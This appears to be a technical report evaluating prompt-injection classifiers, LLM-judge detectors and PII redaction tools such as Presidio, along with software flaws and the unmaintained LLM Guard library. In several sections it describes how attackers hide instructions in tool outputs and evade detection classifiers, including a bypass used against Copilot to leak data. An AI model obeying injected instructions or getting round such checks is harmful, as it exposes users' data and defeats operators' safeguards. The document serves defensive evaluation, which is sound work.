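The software then flags any text whose score is at or above a threshold. LLM Guard and Vigil, another open-source detection tool, show how much the threshold matters, because both ran version 2 of a classifier from the security company Protect AI. With LLM Guard's threshold of 0.92, the classifier caught 99.9% of the attacks in Gakh and Bahsi's test and flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts. With Vigil's recommended 0.98, the figures were 98.6% and 5.0%, and at 0.999 they were 96.8% and 1.4%. Differences in how the two tools prepare text may explain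 some of the gap between their results. The tested version of LLM Guard fixed the threshold in its code and reported only 0 or 1 instead of the score, so its users could not apply a different threshold.

A common way to choose a threshold is to score a sample of harmless text and pick the value that 99% of the scores fall below. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses this method to target a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless text. That rate holds only while the traffic resembles the sample.

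A classifier can also rank texts well and still be hard to use. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), several models separated attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at strict thresholds. The paper attributes this to badly calibrated scores, though its experiments did not test that explanation directly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe a classifier's errors:

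- Recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- False-positive rate = harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests
- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ all requests flagged

Suppose a gateway handles one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier catches 900 attacks and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Its precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), so only about 8% of its alarms are real attacks.

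Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 attacks, its precision would rise to only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for these classifiers, reports a precision of about 7% at the same ratio of harmless requests to attacks.

The burden depends on what happens after an alarm. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged requests at one minute each would take staff about 180 hours. If the gateway blocks them automatically, it turns away 9,990 harmless requests. That may be tolerable when a customer can rephrase a question, but much less so when she is reporting a stolen card.

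The problem often doesn't show up in test results because test sets contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Gakh and Bahsi used 11 attacks for every harmless prompt. They point out that a detector that flagged everything in such a set would score 95.6% on F1, a common measure that combines recall and precision. LLM Guard's precision in their test was 98.9%, but with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would be below 1% in the million-request example.

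### The 2025 comparisons

Gakh and Bahsi compared three open-source tools: LLM Guard 0.3.15, Vigil 0.8.7 and Rebuff 0.1.1. They built a chatbot that answers questions about documents. They then assembled 11,000 prompts that they confirmed made it reveal its hidden instructions, and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Tool | When it raises an alarm | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
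| LLM Guard | Its one classifier flags the prompt | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | Any of four checks flags it | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | Two error-prone checks agree, or either of two others flags it | 83.8% | 0.0% |

Rebuff's figures include repairs that Gakh and Bahsi made themselves, so they don't describe the version people could download. One repair was to a check, also offered by Vigil, that plants a random string in the chatbot's instructions and raises an alarm if the string appears in a reply. As shipped, this check caught almost no attacks in either tool. After the repair, Rebuff's version caught between 41% and 94% of attacks, depending on their type.

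Vigil raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 1,000 harmless prompts, and a true false-positive rate of 0.3% could have produced the same result. At that rate, Vigil would flag about 3,000 harmless requests in the million-request example. Gakh and Bahsi also chose some thresholds using the same prompts they tested on, which makes the results look better than they should.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues also tested nine guardrails, some in two versions, against nine sets of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but Meta's Prompt Guard, one of the tools tested, is designed to catch both. Its first version let through 59.7% of the attacks on average, with results ranging from none in some sets to all in others.

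Prompt Guard still came first in the overall ranking, which gives equal weight to five measures. Two of these are delay and memory use, and Prompt Guard is small and fast. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, let through only 14.1% of attacks when it checked the model's replies, but it used the most memory of any tool and ranked near the bottom. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a company that mainly fears missed attacks.

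### Tests from 2026

Newer tests use text closer to what companies screen, and the older classifiers do worse on it. Three of these tests cover both version 2 of Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025.

Shire and Kim tested ordinary attack prompts and 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble attacks. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), at the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, used 770 harmless prompts from real public-service chatbots and 159 machine-generated attacks in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. They hand-picked the harmless prompts to include some that look suspicious, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

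AI agents are language models that use tools such as email search. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that a tool returns, so companies often run a classifier on that text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers on AgentDojo, a simulation of an assistant that handles tasks such as banking and email.

| Test | Protect AI version 2: attacks caught / harmless texts flagged | Prompt Guard 2: attacks caught / harmless texts flagged |
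|---|---|---|
| Gakh and Bahsi | 99.9% / 12.7% | Not tested |
| Shire and Kim | 85.8% / 21.6% | 36.9% / 15.2% |
| Le and colleagues | 39.6% / about 17% | 15.7% / about 5% |
| Liu | 0.5% / 1% | 69.4% / 1% |

The first three rows use each tool's default threshold. For the last row, Liu set the threshold so that exactly 1% of harmless texts set off an alarm. The false-alarm rates for the Singapore test are calculated from its published precision and recall. Its Prompt Guard figures appear to be for version 2.

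The ranking of the two classifiers reverses in the last row. At its default threshold, Protect AI's classifier flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including routine records with no instructions in them, but only about 1% of ordinary emails. Raising the threshold enough to stop those false alarms made the classifier miss nearly every attack.

False alarms also add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks involved about three and a half tool outputs each. If a single alarm stops a task, Protect AI's classifier would have stopped 69% of harmless tasks, and Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped 2%.

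Liu's explanation is that a classifier catches attacks when the text looks like its training examples. PIGuard, another open classifier, caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also included many of the attacks in a third test, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard did no better on those than on attacks it wasn't trained on. Liu could examine the training data of only two classifiers, so the explanation is well supported for PIGuard and plausible for the rest.

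Training data also helps explain some poor results for Prompt Guard 2. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), both sizes of the classifier missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds, and no method in the study caught more than 12.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the attacks in that study came from BIPIA, and Liu also found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10.4% of BIPIA attacks at the same false-positive rate. The two studies therefore agree more closely than they appear to from their headline numbers.

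Changing the threshold doesn't always help. The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained reached an F1 of 0.988 on familiar text, but it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. No threshold brought this false-alarm rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more for any of their classifiers. In one training run, the best classifier gave almost a third of all the harmless test prompts an attack score of 0.9 or higher.

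Some tools have improved since the 2025 comparisons. In Liu's test, the first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, and its successor flagged 0.6%. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier trained on text like what agents read, flagged none of the harmless outputs and caught 82.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. LLM Guard no longer has a maintainer, so its users can't expect a similar improvement from an update.

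Larger language models can also act as judges. In 2025 Rebuff's judge flagged half of harmless prompts when it ran on GPT-3.5, but 2.1% on GPT-4o. The best judge in the Singapore test, GPT-5.1, caught 79% of attacks and flagged 3 of the 770 harmless prompts. In the million-request example, that rate would still produce about 3,900 false alarms, for a precision of about 17%. GPT-5.1 took about four seconds per prompt, compared with 0.04 seconds for the small classifiers. The judge GovTech uses in its live service takes 1.5 seconds and caught 87% of attacks, but it raised ten times as many false alarms as GPT-5.1.

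### Whether evasion counts as a vulnerability

Researchers have shown that attackers can evade widely used classifiers, so a classifier's recall on a fixed set of attacks is an upper limit on its expected recall against a determined attacker. People disagree about whether such an evasion is a software vulnerability or just an expected error.

One reason to treat a classifier evasion as a vulnerability is that every deployer of a released classifier runs the same file. An evasion that works on one copy should work on the others at the same threshold, just as a coding flaw would. Deployers need to know which versions are affected, and many rely on CVE feeds to find out. A private report with a publication deadline also puts pressure on a vendor that might otherwise keep advertising an old test score.

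The opposing argument is that developers can't fix a statistical error the way they can fix a missing permission check. Adding the check correctly makes the forbidden action impossible. A classifier with 90% recall is expected to miss 100 of every 1,000 attacks, and retraining it to catch one of them may cause it to miss another. Listing a version as "fixed" would overstate what the retraining achieved. If every evasion got a CVE, vulnerability scanners would flag every version of every classifier, and deployers would soon ignore the warnings.

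The CVE programme's rules don't settle whether a missed attack counts as a vulnerability. They define a vulnerability broadly enough to include behaviour that violates a product's security policy, and they leave the first judgement to the body that assigns the identifier, which is often the vendor. Vendors have tended to act on the harm that follows a miss. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could expose company data. The researchers who found it had bypassed Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier as part of the attack, but the CVE describes the exposure of data. Google's bounty programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, similarly excluded jailbreaks but paid for attacks that made a product leak data or take unauthorised actions.

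This approach makes sense for a finished product, because the same miss may be harmless in a chatbot that gives opening hours and serious in one that can send email. It works less well for someone who builds a downloaded classifier into their own product. The classifier's publisher doesn't know what harm a miss could do there, so it has little reason to issue a warning.

A better test is to assign a CVE when someone can identify the faulty code and check that a change removes the problem. Gakh and Bahsi found such a flaw in Rebuff's judge. It came from the tool's design, and a stronger language model did not remove it, but they proposed a specific change to the code. That flaw deserves a CVE, and so does a guardrail reporting a pass when its check has failed, which NVIDIA fixed in NeMo Guardrails without assigning a CVE.

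For ordinary missed attacks, vendors could publish each version's recall and false-positive rates on tests that include the evasions people have reported to them. Deployers could then see whether a new version is better, which a CVE for a single missed prompt would not show.

### Retraining on missed cases

Retraining is the usual response to missed attacks. Chen, Aranda and colleagues retrained a Protect AI classifier on cases it had misclassified (*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, 2026). Its accuracy on prompts set aside for testing rose from 82% to about 93–94%. Accuracy improved most on harmless prompts, so much of the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. The test attacks came from the same collection as the starting material for the retraining, which makes them easier to detect than attacks from a new source.

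Retraining can also create new errors. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught only 13.6% of attacks at its default threshold. After retraining, it caught more than three quarters of attacks planted in Wikipedia text, but it also flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia passages, up from 0%. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 3% on every other source of text, so a test without Wikipedia would not have shown this problem.

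Shire and Kim tried the reverse and trained their classifiers on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they wrote themselves, but the false-alarm rate on prompts from public collections stayed well above their 10% target. A deployer who retrains a classifier therefore needs to test it on a fresh sample of their own harmless traffic as well as on the attacks it used to miss.

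### Combining checks

Adding a second classifier can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the deployer combines the results. Suppose two classifiers each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the gateway flags a request when either classifier does, it catches 99% of attacks but also flags nearly 2% of harmless requests. If it flags a request only when both do, it catches 81% of attacks and flags 0.01% of harmless requests. In the million-request example, about 5% of flagged requests would be attacks under the first rule and 89% under the second.

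Real classifiers often learn from similar examples and make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Le and colleagues combined language-model judges and found that some pairs did better than the better judge in the pair, while others did worse. Every group of four did worse than the best group of three drawn from it.

Another arrangement is to run a fast classifier on every request and send only the flagged ones to a slow judge. In the example, the judge would check 10,890 requests instead of a million, and most customers would notice no delay. This saves money and removes many false alarms, but the judge never checks the 100 attacks that the classifier missed.

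### Limiting what the model may do

Limiting what the model can do is the only one of these measures that still works after every check has missed an attack. A bank could let its chatbot read a customer's balance but require the customer to confirm any payment on a separate screen. Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that decides which actions to take. Liu recommends using classifiers alongside such defences, not instead of them.

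These limits make the assistant less useful. An agent that isn't allowed to act on instructions in an email can't carry out a colleague's legitimate request. Confirmation screens slow customers down, and people who see too many start approving without reading. Separating untrusted text from decisions also takes more engineering than adding a classifier, which needs no change to the model or the agent. That work may not be worth it for a chatbot that only answers public questions. But a classifier alone isn't enough for an agent that can move money or send private files, because even 100 missed attacks in a million requests are too many.

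## Presidio and other PII detectors: what they miss

A PII detector can miss a name or an address even when no one has tried to hide it. In tests published in 2026, Microsoft's Presidio found every item of some kinds of personal data and almost none of others. The way the testers set up Presidio probably also affected the results.

### How Presidio scores a match

Presidio runs small detectors, called recognisers, over the text. Each one looks for particular types of data and scores each match from 0 to 1. The simplest look for a fixed pattern, such as the digits and hyphens of a US Social Security number. For some types, such as card numbers, Presidio also calculates a checksum. The last digit of a card number depends on the others, so a random string of digits usually fails this check.

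Some patterns match too much to be reliable on their own. Any five digits could be a US ZIP code, so an example recogniser from Microsoft gives such matches an initial score of 0.01 and raises it if a suitable context word appears in the sentence. Similarly, almost any nine-digit number could be a driving licence number.

Presidio normally finds names and places using spaCy, an open-source library with a small language model for the task. The model can recognise a name it has never seen, but has more difficulty with unusual place names and misspellings.

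Presidio then discards any match that scores below the deployer's minimum. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes the scores as rough weights that each recogniser assigns. Like the scores from prompt-injection classifiers, they aren't probabilities. In Microsoft's documentation, the default minimum is 0, which keeps every match, however weak.

### A miss that the log can't show

Suppose a bank customer writes, "I'm Priya Raman, the only dentist in Salterby. Please reply to priya@example.com." Salterby is an invented village, and spaCy doesn't recognise it as a place. Presidio replaces the name and email address, but the provider still receives "the only dentist in Salterby". Anyone who looks up dentists in Salterby can identify the customer.

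The log correctly shows two items found, two masked and a request sent without errors. But a detector can record only what it found, so the log would look the same if the message contained a third personal detail. Presidio can also log how it reached its decisions, but this is off by default and wouldn't reveal a village name that no recogniser detected.

The missed village name may also end up in several places. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, point out that companies often copy prompts into application logs and debugging records as well as sending them to the provider. A company that believes its prompts are masked may let more employees read those copies. To find out how much its detector misses, the company needs a sample of its own text in which people have marked the personal data.

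### Tests on messy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how detectors cope with the way people actually type. They compared spaCy on its own, Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that a company can run on its own hardware. The clean set had 100 well-punctuated English examples containing 350 personal details. The messy set had 560 examples containing 2,330 details, divided equally among seven kinds of variation:

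- run-on text without punctuation
- informal conversation
- words that could be either a name or something else
- abbreviations
- several types of personal data packed together
- spelling mistakes
- English mixed with another language

The table gives the recall of Presidio and Qwen.

| Type of data | Presidio: clean / messy | Qwen2.5-3B: clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 0.967 / 0.951 | 0.733 / 0.777 |
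| Location | 0.725 / 0.457 | 0.938 / 0.471 |
| Email address | 1.000 / 0.952 | 1.000 / 0.938 |
| Phone number | 0.800 / 0.763 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Social Security number | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.922 |
| Card number | 0.900 / 0.700 | 1.000 / 0.543 |

Presidio did best on types of PII that a fixed pattern can identify and worst on locations. Its figures for names and locations are identical to spaCy's because it used spaCy to find them, so running both tools would not improve detection of those two types. The paper's introduction reports the fall from 0.725 to 0.457 as the result for all the models, but its detailed results show that Qwen's score fell from 0.938 to 0.471.

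Some of these misses would not have exposed any data. An answer counted as correct only if it overlapped the real item and had the right type. Qwen often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers, and often included the town in a longer street address instead of listing it separately. The table counts both as misses, but a tool that masked everything Qwen found would have hidden the card number and the town. Zafar and Nowaczyk acknowledge the problem with addresses but later treat the same figures as a measure of exposed data. Qwen therefore probably exposed less data than its scores suggest.

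The scoring also overstates the tools' accuracy in some cases, because it counted a finding as correct even if it covered only half of an address. Zafar and Nowaczyk therefore describe their results as an optimistic estimate of how well the tools would redact text.

The location figures may understate performance in ordinary use, since a program invented many of the towns and no model could have seen them in training. But *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical and legal datasets, where Presidio detected email addresses reliably but often missed locations.

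Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each tool only on types of data it fully supports. The results are therefore a fair test of how reliably Presidio finds the types of data it supports, at least in English, but they don't measure how much personal data falls outside its categories.

### Health, religion and 25 languages

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a much wider range of data. The researchers, who work at the software company ServiceNow, used language models to generate 13,427 fictional records in 25 languages, with labels for 51 types of personal information. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. As in *Mind the Gap*, a detection counted as correct if it overlapped the labelled text and had the right type.

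The most sensitive group of PII in the test covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, crime, medical information, allergies and dates of birth. Presidio's recall on this group was 0.07, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even Claude missed almost a quarter of the items, though newer models may do better.

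The gap between Presidio and the language models partly reflects how they were prepared. The paper doesn't say whether Vats and colleagues gave Presidio recognisers for these categories, or configured it for the 24 languages other than English. Presidio's near-zero scores on many types suggest that it often wasn't set up to detect them. The language models' instructions included a guide to the sensitive categories in EU law.

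The 0.07 figure is still a useful warning for a company that installs Presidio and expects it to hide a customer's diagnosis, but it is little evidence of what Presidio could do with suitable recognisers. People can describe an illness in too many ways for extra patterns to be enough, so the company would probably have to connect a trained model.

The exact figures call for caution for other reasons too. Two people who checked a sample agreed on 90.5% of the sensitivity ratings, but much of that agreement could have been chance. Vats and colleagues also warn that generated text may mention religion or health more plainly than real text, which would help the language models.

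They also report that Presidio found only 7% of "obfuscated" items, but this category includes details that someone had already replaced with a word such as "REDACTED". Missing those doesn't expose anyone's personal information.

### What set-up can and can't fix

Presidio can do very well on predictable text with enough preparation. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 résumés containing 900 personal details and used Presidio to remove them, after adding patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, and a rule that removed the applicant's name wherever it appeared. Presidio caught all 900 details. Fixed patterns and the same name rule, without a name-recognition model, caught 800 and missed all 100 referees' names.

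The perfect score came from a very uniform set of résumés, which all followed one layout and had ten first names, ten surnames and only five referees among them. The testers also deliberately left cities and states in place, so the test didn't cover the type of data Presidio detects worst. Speed is a poor reason to skip name detection, since Presidio took about 38 milliseconds per résumé, while a typical call to the language model took more than nine seconds.

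Paid services aren't always better than Presidio, although Microsoft tells Presidio's users that commercial detectors often recognise more types or are more accurate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, measured recall for Social Security numbers across 1,773 documents. Presidio scored 0.97, Google's service 0.93, Amazon's 0.77 and Microsoft's own Azure service 0.70. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven sensitive types the auditors were looking for, so the auditors marked the documents by hand.

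False alarms can also lead to missed data, if they prompt developers to switch off parts of a detector. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio caught about 75% of the personal details in mathematics tutoring transcripts, but that roughly three quarters of what it flagged was something else, often mathematical notation. A tutoring model can't help with an equation that the detector has masked. Equalify, a university tool that processes course materials, runs Presidio with detection of names, dates and locations switched off, because it kept mistaking technical terms and job titles for personal data. That may suit course materials, which contain few private names, but the same settings in a customer service chatbot would let every name through.

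### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a newer detector that uses a trained model instead of patterns for every type of data. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can use it without sending text to OpenAI. It looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

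de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report a recall of 0.98 on a large collection of artificial examples. Their own stress tests are less flattering. When a short English text announced what was coming, as in "my phone number is", the filter recognised 86% of the items that followed. When the clue came afterwards, recall fell to 71%, and with no clue at all it was 58%.

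Recall for phone numbers fell from 92% with a clue in front to 32% without one. Recall for addresses was low either way, at 41% with a clue and 21% without. The test without clues is harsh, since a bare string of digits could be almost anything. But it matters for deployers whose customers paste in spreadsheets and forms, which often contain bare values.

The filter also did worse in languages other than English. With the clue in front, its recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in the eleven other languages tested. The model card doesn't explain why the English figure differs from the 86% above, although both appear to come from the same 1,181 examples. The comparison between languages is probably sound, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

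In an outside test, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured a lower result, a recall of 0.63, on 100 artificial examples supplied with the model. Non-English addresses caused the most misses. The sample is small, was built from seven templates, and predates the August model card.

Privacy Filter's eight categories don't include health or religion. It scored 0.57 on the most sensitive group in *REDACT*, but Vats and colleagues warn that much of that score came from its broad label for account numbers and other identifiers, and that it still did poorly on categories such as religion.

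Companies can train the filter further on their own text. On a set of legal questions and medical consultations, training on a tenth of the available examples raised recall from 0.80 to 0.96 and removed most of the false alarms. Someone first has to label the examples according to what the company considers private. The model card recommends human review for medical, legal and financial work.

OpenAI says its filter doesn't guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and Microsoft doesn't guarantee that Presidio will find everything. The test results support both warnings. A company that tells customers it removes all personal data before using a language model is promising more than the makers of its detector do.

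### When the detector is an outside model

In *REDACT*, large language models found far more of the sensitive data, so a company might want to use one as its detector. But most of the strongest models run on somebody else's servers, so the company has to send each message there unmasked to check it.

Suppose a message contains ten personal details. If a detector on the company's own server finds eight, the other two go to the chatbot's provider unmasked. If the company uses an outside model that finds all ten, the chatbot's provider receives none, but the outside model's provider has received all ten. If the same provider runs both services, the masking hides nothing from it.

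How much this matters depends on what the outside company does with the text. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) lists four risks: the provider may log prompts, keep them, train on them, or have to hand them over in a legal case. A contract can rule out training and limit how long the provider keeps text, but it can't prevent a break-in or override a court order. An outside detector is easier to justify when its operator already holds the same data for another purpose, such as a cloud company that hosts the bank's customer records.

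Running a model locally avoids the disclosure. Qwen2.5-3B and Privacy Filter make this practical, and the company can combine them with Presidio's patterns. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend such a combination because the tools tend to fail on different inputs. In their test, for example, Presidio found every Social Security number and Qwen found every phone number. Combining tools takes more computing power, produces more false alarms and adds another model to maintain.

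Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 prompts and masked the personal data in them locally, using fixed patterns and Presidio with one of spaCy's smaller models. About 12% of people's names remained unchanged, as did 26% of organisations' names and 80% of employee numbers. The last figure is easy to improve, because a company knows the format of its own employee numbers and can add a pattern for them.

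Descriptions such as "the only dentist in Salterby" are much harder to detect because they need not contain a name or number. In 200 prompts that identified people or organisations this way, 95% of the descriptions survived at least in part. That figure overstates the danger, since a description counts as partly leaked if as few as four consecutive characters remain. Still, masking one phrase often leaves enough to identify someone.

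They also tried answering simple requests with a small local model, so that those prompts never left the computer. For ordinary text full of personal details, a classifier kept 94% of the prompts local. Masking and rewriting the rest brought the share of details that leaked down to 0.6%. The test didn't measure the quality of the small model's answers. Answering locally makes sense for routine questions, but a company that bought access to a powerful model presumably wants to use it for more than a few of its requests.

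### Software flaws in Presidio and Flair

In April 2026, Snyk's entry for *presidio-analyzer*, the package that does Presidio's detection, listed no known security issues. The entry doesn't cover Presidio's other packages, such as the ones for masking data and handling images. The lack of known issues may also mean that few people have looked for flaws.

The closest documented flaw is in Flair, another open-source library that can recognise names. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes CVE-2026-3071, which lets a malicious model file run code on the machine that loads it. Esteban Tonglet of HiddenLayer found that one of Flair's functions opens language model files unsafely. NVIDIA's NeMo Framework had a similar flaw in how it read checkpoints.

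HiddenLayer emailed Flair's maintainers on 11 December 2025, had received no reply by 8 January 2026, and emailed again on 12 February. Its timeline lists no reply before it published the flaw on 26 February. The advisory covers every version from 0.4.1 to the latest. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, still listed no fixed version in August.

HiddenLayer scored the Flair flaw 8.4 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the Guardrails AI flaw that let a RAIL file run code. The Flair score assumes that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although somebody has to load the malicious file. The lower score seems more realistic on that point. CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers couldn't easily automate it.

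Nobody has shown that a PII detector loads the affected part of Flair. Presidio doesn't use Flair by default, so a standard installation isn't exposed. Microsoft offers sample code for adding it, and a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows that the add-on uses Flair's name-tagging models. According to Flair, its standard English name-tagging model is built on Flair embeddings, the component HiddenLayer used in its demonstration. But the add-on opens the model through a different function, and the published records don't show whether that function then calls the unsafe one.

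The flaw may therefore affect deployers who have added Flair to Presidio. The risk is small if the model comes from Flair's official page, because an attacker would have to replace that file or persuade the deployer to load another one. The risk is greater for a company that tries name-recognition models from unknown publishers, for instance to cover a language the official models don't support.

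Flair has another flaw of the same kind, CVE-2026-76843, published on 24 August 2026. A 2024 record had listed version 0.15.0 as the fix for an unsafe function that groups similar texts, because the developers had dropped the feature. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-76843* (2026), the faulty file was still in the downloadable packages for versions 0.15.0 and 0.15.1. A PII detector has little reason to use that function, but a company that trusted the 2024 record would have believed that upgrading had removed the function.

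If an attacker got code running inside a PII detector, they could read every message before it was masked. LiteLLM runs Presidio on separate servers, which helps keep the provider keys away from such an attacker but doesn't protect the messages. A deployer can reduce the risk by blocking the detector's server from connecting to the internet, since it doesn't need to connect once it has loaded its models.

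## LLM Guard: a security library left without maintenance

LLM Guard, the open-source library of ready-made scanners, still installs and runs but is no longer maintained. Its last release came out in May 2025, and in July 2026 its owner archived the project on GitHub, which made the code read-only. Its detection models are no longer updated either, but other companies' products still use one of them.

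### Two changes of owner

Laiyer AI built LLM Guard, whose code repository dates from 27 July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Guard*. On 31 January 2024, the security company Protect AI (2024) announced that it had bought Laiyer AI. Protect AI promised a commercial version with more features and kept the original free.

According to the announcement, LLM Guard was downloaded more than 2.5 million times a month. This figure probably refers to downloads of the detection models from Hugging Face, since Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* reports 4.1 million downloads of its first prompt-injection classifier alone. It can't refer to the library on PyPI, which had about 3 million downloads in total by June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*.

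The first sale did the project no obvious harm. In mid-2024 it closed reported issues in 15 days on average, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / llm-guard issue stats*. Protect AI also published a second version of the classifier that year. Snyk's *llm-guard* dates version 0.3.15 of the library to 22 August 2024.

Development then slowed. Protect AI had accepted a total of 89 code changes by July 2024 and only 94 by February 2025, when *protectai / llm-guard* listed 24 unresolved issues, a number that rose to 33 by October 2025. The last release, 0.3.16, came nine months after the one before it.

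Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben attributes the project's decline to the change in priorities that follows an acquisition. That can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown began months before this acquisition.

A conflict with paid products seems at least as likely a cause. Protect AI had already said it would reserve its more accurate classifiers for commercial partners. Palo Alto Networks sells Prisma AIRS, which looks for prompt injection and masks personal data, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. Neither owner had much commercial reason to improve a free alternative. This is an inference, since Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have explained the decision publicly.

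### The archive date and the notice

The LLM Guard repository is archived, and a notice from Protect AI says it no longer maintains the project or its Hugging Face models, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. The exact archive date, 9 July 2026, comes from Ben of Grepture, which sells a gateway as a replacement for LLM Guard. Grepture gains from the news but has little reason to invent the date.

Deployers could easily have missed that maintenance had stopped. In May 2026, a year after the last release, the project's PyPI page, Protect AI's *LLM Guard*, still read "we're constantly improving and updating the repository".

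Automatic ratings of open-source projects were no more reliable. In October 2026 beam's *protectai/llm-guard* labelled the archived project "stable", because the label describes the pace of change and an archived project doesn't change. But beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) labelled Guardrails AI "stalling", though it had received a code change in August. A deployer who compared only the labels would have chosen the archived library.

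### Ageing code

An archived library can stop working, or become unsafe, because the software around it keeps changing. LLM Guard supports Python 3.10 to 3.12, so a team that moves to Python 3.13 can't install the last release. Python 3.12 is due to receive security fixes until October 2028, so teams can run LLM Guard on a supported version of Python only until about then.

Flaws in LLM Guard's dependencies will probably cause trouble sooner. In November 2024 Snyk listed no known vulnerabilities in version 0.3.15 or the packages it relied on. By June 2026 a community-run copy of the project had fixed two dependency flaws, according to PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*. One fix, for CVE-2026-26007, required a newer version of Presidio's masking package. The other was for a flaw in transformers, the library that runs the detection models.

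Deployers can't always install such fixes themselves, because LLM Guard requires particular versions of some dependencies. Guardrails AI's limit on LiteLLM versions caused the same problem, but that project still had a maintainer who could raise it.

Deployers have a fair chance of noticing these problems through a failed installation, a crash or an alert from a vulnerability scanner. A flaw in LLM Guard's own code is harder to learn about, because researchers can no longer report it through the project's issue tracker. The CVE list may also stay empty only because nobody has followed up.

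The unmaintained package is also a supply-chain risk. Protect AI uploaded version 0.3.16 without PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, so an old publishing token may still exist that someone could steal. Deployers who stay on LLM Guard should pin version 0.3.16 and its checksum in a lock file, and be suspicious of any unannounced release.

### Ageing detection

An outdated scanner can miss what it was built to detect without crashing or raising an alert. If a cloud provider introduces a new format for its API keys, LLM Guard's secrets scanner may let those keys through, and the request will be logged with nothing found.

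When Protect AI released the second classifier, it called security a "moving target" and suggested that low training costs could allow weekly updates. The file history of Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 11 changes, the last of which added a licence file.

Rerunning an old test won't reveal the problem, because the classifier's file doesn't change and will give the same scores on the same prompts in 2030 as it did in 2024. A deployer needs to test it on recently published attacks, current key formats, and a fresh sample of harmless messages, since customers' writing changes too. If recall on the new attacks is well below recall on the old ones, the detector is becoming outdated.

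Nobody seems to have measured how quickly LLM Guard's scanners become less effective with age. The classifier did much worse in some 2026 tests than in a 2025 one, but the tests used different kinds of text and different thresholds, so comparing them can't separate the effect of age from that of difficulty. The scanners surely become outdated at different rates. A limit on message length or a list of a company's competitors needs little work from the library's maintainers, while a prompt-injection classifier needs updates because attackers look for inputs unlike those it was trained on.

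A coding error can also be mistaken for an outdated detection model. The community copy lists a fix for the scanner that masks personal data, which had not properly applied the language the deployer chose. A company that saw the scanner miss names in Spanish messages might have wrongly blamed the model.

### The classifier in other products

Protect AI's classifier is a separate download, so companies that have never installed LLM Guard may depend on the classifier. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service* lists it as a detector customers can use. On 28 October 2026, more than three months after the archiving, Mixpeek's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* still offered it for deployment without mentioning that maintenance had ended.

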